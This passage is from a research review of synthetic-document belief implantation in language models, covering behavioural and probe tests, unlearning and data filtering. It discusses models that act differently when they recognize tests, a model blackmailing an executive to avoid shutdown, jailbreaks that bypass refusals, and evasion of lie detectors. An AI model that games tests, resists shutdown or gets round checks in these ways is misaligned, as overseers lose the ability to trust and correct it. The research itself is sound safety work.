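They generated up to about 500 documents for each of thousands of false facts. They gave Qwen3-8B a fact in the tag, followed by a document that presupposed the fact, training it to predict only the document. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They also included ordinary requests with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. They then tested the model on facts left out of training.

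The belief rate again counts only answers that act on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, the researchers included ambiguous answers in the total, so their measure is stricter.

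The variety of facts mattered more than the number of documents about each one. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 1 to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

The same AI model wrote both the training facts and the test facts, which probably made the test easier. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the rate started much lower but also rose with more training facts, from about 0.16 after 100 facts to 0.6 after 4,000.

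The method did nearly as well as ordinary SDF on causal implications and Fermi estimates for most facts. In practical tasks, the model cited the prompt far more often than with ordinary SDF. The method also did worse on events after the knowledge cutoff, which are easy to implant with ordinary SDF. The model had no other information about these events, so it attributed the information to the prompt.

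The trained model's beliefs were also weaker under pressure. The researchers asked each model about a false fact, asked whether it was sure, and then told it that authoritative references contradicted it. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model and 55% after reinforcement learning. Models trained by SDF on a single fact resisted this pressure better than either trained version.

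The results are harder to interpret because the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag anywhere, including in its written reasoning. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the fact. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning similarly made its model mention shortcuts less often.

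The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but that figure drops to at most 20% when counting only the times it did so without citing the prompt. They conclude that it was mostly following the tag, though the training would have looked successful to a developer who checked only the model's actions.

### Facts that a model knows but does not use

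Most safety uses require a model to act on an implanted belief when nobody has raised the subject. Apollo Research reported in May 2026 that getting models to do this was one of its biggest difficulties with SDF. The models it used, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, recalled the implanted information well when asked about it directly. But their reasoning and actions often didn't change in the tests that the information was meant to influence. By the working definition, these models did not believe the information.

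Slocum and colleagues' good results on practical tasks don't contradict this, because their tasks could contain strong hints. In one, the model had to improve a trading program, and the instructions mentioned that human traders seemed to place orders at certain percentage levels, which is very close to the Fibonacci claim. A model that needs such a reminder may not use the fact without it. Apollo Research also used different models and altered the recipe, so hints are only one possible reason for the difference.

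To make the implanted information easier for the model to recall, Apollo dropped some of the precautions described above. It stopped using the document tag and, in some experiments, the web pages. A developer therefore has to choose between a fact that comes up in unrelated conversations and one that may not come up when it matters.

Another remedy was to write documents closer to the task. If the test involved rewriting a program in TypeScript, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect. A document saying that European rules require a particular kind of error handling when rewriting TypeScript programs was more likely to work. But a model trained on the second document may only have learned how to write TypeScript. Its code would look the same whether or not it believed anything about regulators, and it might not handle errors that way in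 another programming language.

The most effective remedy was to put the test prompts at the start of the training documents. This made some models write like web pages instead of answering as assistants, and Apollo largely stopped using it. It would also make the test a poor guide to real use, where the developer doesn't know the prompts in advance.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests more directly whether a belief works as intended. It studies documents meant to limit the harm from training that rewards hacking. It adapts the tests of Slocum and colleagues and also asks the model to judge examples of the reward hacking it will later be trained on. This added test matters because a general belief about reward hacking is of little use if the model doesn't apply it to its own behaviour.

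### When the model recognizes the test

None of these experiments can rule out that a model acts on a claim only when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models examined distinguished internally between test prompts and prompts from real use. They therefore had the information they would need to act differently in tests, though this doesn't mean that they did.

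The error could go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it realizes that its actions have no real consequences. In a test of belief, a model might give the answer it thinks its developers want, or it might treat a strange question as a game and abandon a claim it would rely on in real work.

Suppose a model that truly believes a claim passes 90% of belief tests. A second model doesn't believe the claim but plays along when it recognizes a test. It passes 90% of the tests it recognizes and 10% of the others. If it recognizes 95% of them, its overall pass rate is

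0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

Distinguishing 86% from 90% would take hundreds of questions, and a gap that small could also arise because some facts are harder to implant than others. More tests of the same kind would add little, since nearly all the useful information comes from the few that the second model doesn't recognize as tests. In real use, it would act on the claim only 10% of the time.

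Harder questions don't settle whether a model believes an implanted fact or is only pretending to. Telling a model to doubt the fact exposes one that is pretending because it was instructed to, but a model with its own reasons to pretend could recognize the request as part of the test. The document-trained models in these experiments probably couldn't have kept up this pretense, but that assumption is much less safe for the more capable models that developers would most want to control.

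Beliefs about the model's own situation are especially hard to test. Sutradhar and Roger gave their 27-billion-parameter model a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It resorted to blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without any added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag described the scenario as real use. That difference could easily be chance. The model rarely suspected a test even without the added fact, so the fact had little suspicion to reduce. Even a clear change in behaviour would not have shown whether the model believed the fact or was merely going along with it, and Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that it believed facts of this kind.

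A researcher commenting on Wang and colleagues' work proposed a stricter test. The developer would teach a model 100 false facts and use 50 of them to train it to tell true facts from false ones. The developer would then test whether it could identify the other 50. Because the training would reward the model for revealing what it knows, the result would depend less on its willingness to cooperate. If the model failed, that would be stronger evidence that it believed the facts than any number of interview answers consistent with them. A model that succeeded might have disbelieved the facts all along, or it might have learned to recognize traces of the synthetic documents. The researcher expected Wang and colleagues' models to identify the false facts.

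## Evidence from inside the model that a fact is believed

Behavioural tests can mislead researchers if a model recognizes them. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, are harder to fake because ordinary training scores only the text. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for signs that an implanted fact is held in the same way as the rest of what the model knows.

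### How a truth probe works

The usual tool is a truth probe, a classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains how to build one. Researchers collect statements that they can label with confidence and that the model should have learned about, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last word. Activations at each word can reflect only the text up to that point, so the last word's activations are the ones that can reflect the whole sentence.

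The probe receives these numbers but not the sentence. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

- x is the list of activations.
- w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.
- b is a constant.
- σ, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

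The probe classes a statement as true if p is above 0.5. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the w and b that bring p close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced a shortcut called mass-mean probing, which sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

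Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes earlier in 2023, using small neural networks instead of the linear formula. They collected about 6,000 statements on six subjects and tested each probe on a subject they had left out of its training, with fairly good results. Burns and colleagues (2022) found a way to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, pairs each statement with its negation and trains the probe to minimize

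(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. It also pushes the outputs to extremes, since the penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. The outputs therefore can't show how confident the model is. Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers.

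Marks and Tegmark added evidence that larger models represent truth along a single direction in their activations, and that pushing activations along this direction changes which statements a model treats as true.

### What a probe may track instead of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four conditions for belief-like representations, rebuilt the first two methods on a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. Their probes in the style of Azaria and Mitchell are the ones described earlier that failed on negated sentences. At the last layer, these probes were 83% accurate on scientific facts and 41% accurate on negated versions. If adding "not" had never changed a probe's output, accuracy on the negated versions would have been about 17%, so the word changed some outputs but not enough of them. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies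 to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

The label-free method did no better. Its probes met their training goal almost perfectly but were between 50% and 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, although about half of each kind were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies both terms of the formula.

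Better training sentences would probably fix the problem with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a more general problem would remain, because researchers can only label uncontroversial statements, whose truth coincides with many other properties. A probe might instead track whether a claim is commonly believed, or whether textbooks assert it. Checking for consistency doesn't rule these out, since the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its denial also add up to 1.

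A truth probe may also respond to how often the model has read a claim. This is a particular concern for implanted facts, because document training presents a false claim in invented articles and textbooks. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is positive when the model represents a claim as true, and the second measures how often the model has read the claim. In the probe's training data, true statements average (1, 1) and false ones average (−1, −1), so mass-mean probing gives the weights w = (2, 2) and the bias b = 0.

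| Statement | Activations | w · x | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and often printed | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| False and rarely printed | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| True but rarely printed | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| False but repeated in thousands of synthetic documents | (−1, 3) | 4 | 0.98 |

The implanted falsehood scores as highly as a familiar truth, even though this model represents it as false.

A probe can also extract information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. You can forecast prices accurately by reversing his advice, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or invest according to them. Marks and Tegmark partly address this problem with experiments that changed activations and showed that the model uses the direction they found. A probe trained on other data might find a different direction and would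 need the same check.

### Standard probes on implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained logistic probes to separate true from false statements, using 200 statements about categories, such as that a Colombian airline is a company or that it is a plant. They then ran the probes on multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact. A fact passed only when the probe classed the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false. Facts implanted through documents passed at a high rate, except for the most egregious ones. Facts that the researchers had only stated in a prompt also passed at a high rate.

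The probe result for prompting seems to conflict with the behavioural tests, in which prompted models often gave up a fact when challenged. This is probably because a probe measures how the model treats a claim in its current context, which includes the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues added the instruction to doubt recent training and probed again, the readings fell more for prompted facts than for facts taught through training documents. The probes and the behavioural tests therefore agree when the model is challenged in the same way. A developer who probes a model only without challenging it could mistake a shallow belief for a deep one.

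The probes were also less reliable outside the multiple-choice format. On ordinary chat answers, they often classified the false version as true even in the original model, which had never been taught it.

### Looking for any difference at all

A standard probe tests whether an implanted fact looks more like a truth than a falsehood, but a fact that passes could still look different from both. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by using adversarial probes to look for any direction in the model's activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. The method resembles the proposal to train a model to sort half of its implanted facts and then test it on the rest, except that a probe does the sorting, so the test doesn't rely on the model's answers.

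The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

The probes' misses on events after the cutoff were expected, since nothing else in the model contradicts those claims. The three earlier events are better evidence that training can replace what a model knew, but three is a very small sample. The probes were also linear and read a single layer of a fairly small model, so a more flexible classifier might have caught what they missed.

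A model may still believe an implanted fact that a probe detects. People can often tell what they learned at school from what they read last week, and still believe both. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing synthetic material. When they left these out, the probes detected more of the events before the cutoff, which suggests that the training itself leaves a detectable trace, separate from whether a fact is true.

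To find out what one such probe relied on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some features were expected, such as one that responds to conspiracy theories and another that responds to false claims about geography. Others responded to descriptions of something as normal or conventional. The researchers suspect that the probe was relying on how often the synthetic documents call their claims surprising, which has nothing to do with disbelief. Another feature responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. This is more worrying, because a model that represents a claim as hypothetical may be considering it without believing it.

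Egregious facts look different inside the model and fail when someone questions them, so the internal and behavioural evidence agree. The evidence disagrees for subtle facts, such as the claim about Roman concrete, which document-trained models mostly defended but probes could still pick out. Behaviour matters more if the aim is to mislead someone who can only chat with the model. The internal difference also matters if the model might examine itself. Slocum and colleagues note that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the technique could use these differences to infer which of its beliefs were false.

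### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

If a model really accepts a new fact, related beliefs should change too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to look for such changes in Llama 3 models with three billion and eight billion parameters. The study implanted three false claims: bad advice on baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of arithmetic depend on location. Each claim was paired with 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, along with their negations. The table gives the average change in a mass-mean probe's output after training.

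| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Likely consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable arithmetic | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Variable arithmetic | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, the consequences always became more likely, but the readings for unrelated statements also moved. In the larger model, the readings for unrelated statements mostly stayed the same, and only the arithmetic claim clearly spread to its consequences. This result is weaker than Slocum and colleagues' behavioural tests suggest, since their models usually gave answers that fitted a false fact's implications. However, the two studies used different models, and some of these consequences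 are remote. For example, a new dwarf planet makes it only slightly more likely that schools revised their science curricula in 2025.

The probe's outputs are also poor estimates of probability. Before training on the arithmetic claim, its average output for the smaller model was 0.64 for the claim's consequences and 0.59 for their negations. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but these averages add up to 1.23. Before training on the dwarf planet claim, the probe already gave the false claim itself 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one, which left little room for an increase.

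Statements with very low or very high readings moved the most, and they moved towards the middle. This is partly because a reading near zero has little room to fall, although the unrelated statements showed no such trend.

Most importantly for safety, training on false facts made the probe separate plainly true statements from plainly false ones less clearly. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average outputs for the two fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe after training didn't remove the effect. Training on ordinary dialogues left the gap unchanged, and the author concludes that false facts in particular cause the damage. But training on maths problems, which are not false, reduced the gap to 0.75. Synthetic documents about true facts would have been a better comparison, but the study did not include them.

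Sutradhar and Roger found similar damage without using a probe. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite, and measured the probability that the model would continue with "real". For the invented things, this probability was 0.008 in the original Qwen3-8B and averaged 0.34 across 25 copies, each document-trained on one false fact. Training on a single falsehood had made the models much more likely to accept others, while the probability they gave to "real" for real things hardly changed.

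The damage was smaller, at 0.12, in the model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe any fact in a tag. A developer who plans to use an altered model for ordinary work may care more about this kind of side effect than about whether the model believes the implanted fact.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training on one subject also changes a model's activations when it reads about something else. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random texts. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences.

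Researchers read these differences in two ways. One method finds the words closest to a difference, which included "culinary" for a model trained on the false cake advice. The other adds the difference to the model's activations as it writes, which makes the output resemble the model's training documents. With the difference added, the cake model wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

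The researchers then gave an AI agent the results and had it work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of the models had implanted facts, and the rest had other narrow training. After asking each model five questions, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect the trace comes from overfitting, in which the model learns to expect its training subject everywhere. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with those of the original model. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding one web page to the training data for every ten synthetic documents greatly weakened the trace, and when the two were equal in number,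 the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. But in one small Llama model, the added pages also weakened belief in the implanted facts.

These traces show what the training was about but don't show whether the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they told models that their recent training had contained false information and asked them to identify it. The models named the implanted fact about as often as when they were told the information was true. The fact was prominent, but nothing suggests that the models had marked it as false.

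The traces still matter for secrecy, because anyone with the weights of both versions can make the comparison. Comparing against the version from before chat training also works, and developers of open models often publish that version.

### Counting words of doubt

To measure belief without relying on what the model wrote, Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates activations in the middle of a model into words. For each layer, the lens fits a matrix that estimates how that layer's activations will affect those of the last layer, then applies the model's own final step to turn the result into a ranked list of tokens. They counted how many of the top ten tokens meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. They assumed that such words would tend to show up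 in the model's activations when it repeated something it took to be false.

The count averaged 0.53 just after the original model read a false fact in the tag, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. A model trained on documents about that false fact scored 0.006 on it, but 0.32 on facts implanted in other models. The model trained to believe the tag scored about the same on false facts (0.013) as on true ones (0.010).

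These results call for caution because the lens shows only which words the activations make more likely. Sutradhar and Roger had removed hedging and any hint of the true fact from their training documents, so the model learned that words of doubt rarely follow a fact in the tag. That could lower the count without changing what the model takes to be true. Training also lowered the count for false statements placed in the prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. They ruled out one possible error by fitting a new lens to each trained model, which gave the same results.

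The lens results match behaviour across models. The original model had the highest count and almost never kept a false fact after two rebuttals, while the trained models had low counts and kept it about half the time. But within the model trained only on documents, the count didn't predict which facts would survive the rebuttals (correlation +0.03), so a model can evidently show no sign of doubt about a claim and still abandon it when someone objects. After reinforcement learning, the count predicted survival moderately well (−0.37).

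### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning rewarded exactly the answers that their belief rate counts, those that act on the fact without citing the prompt. Suppose a model acts on a fact in 90 of 100 answers and cites the prompt in 30 of those 90, for a belief rate of 60%. If training teaches it only to leave out the citations, the rate rises to 90% even though the model believes nothing new. After such training, a missing citation may no longer be evidence that the model treats the fact as its own knowledge, because the model could have learned only to stop citing the prompt.

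In one failed attempt, the model reached a belief rate of 100% by writing almost no reasoning, which left little room to mention the prompt. In another, 17% of the answers that earned the reward did not express genuine belief.

The lens was not part of the reward, so it is a fairer test. But the count was already close to zero before the reinforcement learning, so it couldn't show whether belief had grown since. The model did hold on to facts somewhat more often under the rebuttals, which suggests a modest real gain. A probe would also become a less fair test if a developer kept adjusting the training until the probe classed every implanted fact as true.

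### Checking the detectors themselves

Fine-tuning can also break a lie detector even when the model wasn't trained to evade it. In *Did You Lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models they had instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to lie. For the three detectors that didn't read the model's written reasoning, median accuracy was 81–85% on instructed lies but only 50–65% on trained ones, where 50% is chance. One probe worked well on a deceptive behaviour produced by a prompt but failed when training produced the same behaviour. Belief modification could have the same problem, since training on documents is also fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues reduced the risk by training their standard probes on the altered model, but they still had to assume that its implanted facts and its ordinary knowledge work in the same way.

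Even a reliable truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

To test a detector, researchers need a model they know believes one thing and says another. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving what the model believes is already a form of lie detection. They tried to avoid the circularity by checking that their models revealed the hidden belief in their written reasoning and used it in new tasks that never asked about it. The second check is behavioural, so probes can add to behavioural evidence but can't yet replace it.

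## Tests of removing or overwriting dangerous knowledge

To stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, a developer only has to make sure that nobody can get accurate instructions out of it, whatever the model believes. Filters and refusals have the same aim, so belief modification competes with them most directly here. Researchers have tried suppressing dangerous knowledge after pretraining, overwriting it with falsehoods, and never teaching it in the first place.

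### Suppressing what a model has learned

Unlearning methods usually start with two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget and one on what it should keep. Gradient difference, one of the simplest methods, trains the model to minimize

−L(forget) + α × L(retain)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and α sets how much weight the retained subjects get. The minus sign reverses training on the unwanted subject, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the activations towards a random pattern when the model reads about the unwanted subject, and keeps them close to their original values for other text.

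*K-Bench* (2026), a test of thirteen unlearning methods, notes that such methods treat a model's answers to test questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. Other methods intervene while the model is answering, without changing its weights. These may hide the answer but leave the underlying representation intact, which would effectively make them output controls.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which unlearning a fact must remove all information about it from the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly unlearned that year, its weights should be the same as if the organization had been founded in 1949, apart from chance differences in training. Any other difference would mean that the weights still contain information about the year.

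To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, Deeb and Roger had Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so a model that got the remaining dates right must still have had them in its weights.

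The unlearning methods tested were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. When unlearning lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, for facts learned in pretraining. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent this recovery. With RMU, retraining brought back the dates even when accuracy on other subjects had dropped to 25%.

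*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that this happens because unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses all the unwanted facts. Retraining on some of them would then remove the mechanism and restore the others.

The results were different for the birthdays of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35%. Researchers who teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore overestimate how well their method would work on knowledge from pretraining. The test could also miss knowledge that remains, because if each fact were hidden separately, retraining on some might not reveal the rest. Recovering the facts is good evidence that the model still had them, but failing to recover them is weaker evidence that they were gone.

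### Overwriting it with falsehoods

Wang and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku false accounts of how to make the poison ricin, methamphetamine and a Molotov cocktail, and how to break into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. The altered models at first refused to help with any of these. When the researchers used a jailbreak, an input designed to get past refusals, the models almost always gave the false account. The instructions for a Molotov cocktail called for orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves. With a second kind of jailbreak, the models gave the false account every time.

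However, the second jailbreak didn't work at all on the unaltered model, which suggests that the training had weakened the refusals. Scores on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, also fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues describe the altered models as only slightly more harmful, but if the score is the share of requests handled safely, failures rose from 4% to 10%. Making a model safer on four subjects this way could make it less safe on all the others. General abilities stayed roughly the same, and the models with false beliefs about ricin and methamphetamine did no worse on college chemistry.

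The orange juice recipe also shows how hard it is to write a useful falsehood. Most people would see that the recipe is wrong and look elsewhere. A more convincing one would need errors that the attacker can't spot, without being dangerous in some other way. Wang and colleagues leave open whether malicious users could cross-check the answers, and whether a model with access to other tools could still help them.

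A false answer also doesn't show that the model has lost the true one. In the closest earlier test, Deeb and Roger trained a model on wrong answers, and most of the knowledge came back. But they had written a statement for every wrong option in a multiple-choice question, so the model was trained on several incompatible falsehoods about each fact. Synthetic documents that consistently give the same false account might displace the truth more thoroughly.

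Fabien Roger, who worked on both studies, proposed the stricter test described earlier. The developer trains the model to distinguish 50 of its 100 implanted facts from the truth, then tests it on the other 50. The design follows the retraining test above, which Roger also describes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*.

Suppose the model has to choose between the real and the implanted version of each of the 50 remaining facts. If it can only guess, it will get about 25 right, and it will get 33 or more right less than 2% of the time. A score of 40 would therefore be clear evidence that it can still tell the versions apart. A score of 27 would be harder to interpret. A model that remembered five facts and guessed the other 45 would average 27.5, and an attacker might need only one of those five.

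Roger expected the models in Wang and colleagues' study to be able to tell the facts apart, although Slocum and colleagues later concluded that document training often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs. The jailbreak results are evidence only that training can achieve the easier goal of misleading someone who can only chat with the model.

### Never teaching it

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents on biology relevant to weapons before pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Another version used a classifier to identify and keep harmless documents among those flagged in the final stage. Filtering increased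 the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the 868 questions left after the most guessable were removed, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%. The filtered models kept around half of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. Some of their remaining lead probably came from skill at taking tests, because the filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

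Other abilities changed little. With the classifier version, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, while scores on three tests of common sense and reading rose slightly.

O'Brien and colleagues also report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They retrained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, over 10,000 steps. One of the safeguards they compared was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful material. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models the unwanted subject.

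The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking made them worse at this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence withstood a combination of attacks.

### Adding falsehoods to filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a filtered model wrong information would protect it further. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce two altered versions of a collection of papers on the unwanted subject. One version contained errors a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final stage of training.

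The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on one multiple-choice test. On the other tests they gave no benefit, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text helped the models guess well. They also suspect that the documents failed to implant a coherent set of false beliefs because each paper was rewritten separately, so its errors did not have to agree with those in other papers.

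This result is evidence that overwriting gets harder as the subject grows. Inventing a false way to make one poison is manageable, but a false version of virology would have to be consistent across thousands of papers. The result doesn't contradict the demonstration by Wang and colleagues, who wrote all their documents on a subject from a single description and checked which account the model gave.

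O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Smaller models trained without toxic and harmful text showed little extra resistance to retraining and were more vulnerable to some prompts. Training these models on documents that showed willing but incompetent answers to harmful requests didn't help either.

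### What later studies found

Removing whole documents to get rid of a few dangerous sentences can discard a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Restoring the model's medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU.

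Rathi and Radford found that removing medical knowledge with their most thorough form of token filtering made a model better at learning which questions to refuse, although one might expect the opposite. After refusal training, this model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. By contrast, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

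Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression in *DETER*. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. A larger loss on biology questions means more damage to this neighbouring subject.

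| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) | Compared with document filtering | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.59 |

Suppression during pretraining was far harder to undo than RMU and did less damage to the model's performance on biology. But two million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text used to pretrain the model. The measure also tracks knowledge only loosely. The filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and it can hardly have learned medicine from that. Much of the improvement probably came from learning how medical papers are worded.

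Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other tasks. But about $80 of computing time restored the lost performance, even in the largest model, which has three billion parameters. The researchers estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

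That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues consider getting that data the real obstacle, noting that even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering therefore offers more protection where the information is scarce and takes expertise to assemble, but little against an attacker who already has a good collection of documents.

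It is unclear how well these results carry over to the best current models, which are far larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, but Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger models needed more. None of these experiments tested whether a model that reasons at length could work out the missing facts from the science it still knows.

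### Compared with filters

An output filter works only while the developer controls how people use the model, and nobody can recall an open model once it is released, as the University of Oxford (2025) noted in its announcement of *Deep Ignorance*.

| Safeguard | If the weights are public | If the model sits behind a company's service |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | No protection | Block what they recognize, and the company can update them |
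| Refusal training | Cheap to undo | Holds until someone finds a jailbreak |
| Unlearning | Usually cheap to undo | Makes knowledge harder to reach, but some jailbreaks still work |
| Overwriting | No good evidence that it lasts | A successful jailbreak may produce a false answer |
| Filtered pretraining data | Harder to undo, but affordable for someone with the right data | Little to extract from memory, but the model can use documents it is given |

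A company that keeps its weights private has practical reasons to filter a model's outputs. It can correct a mistake in the filter without retraining the model, and can switch the filter off for a vaccine researcher whose identity it has checked. A model that never learned the subject can't help that researcher from memory. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving such a model a database of sensitive information that only trusted users can reach, so that the company controls access to the database instead of checking every answer. But training data has to be filtered before pretraining, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to repeat pretraining whenever a developer finds something else to remove.

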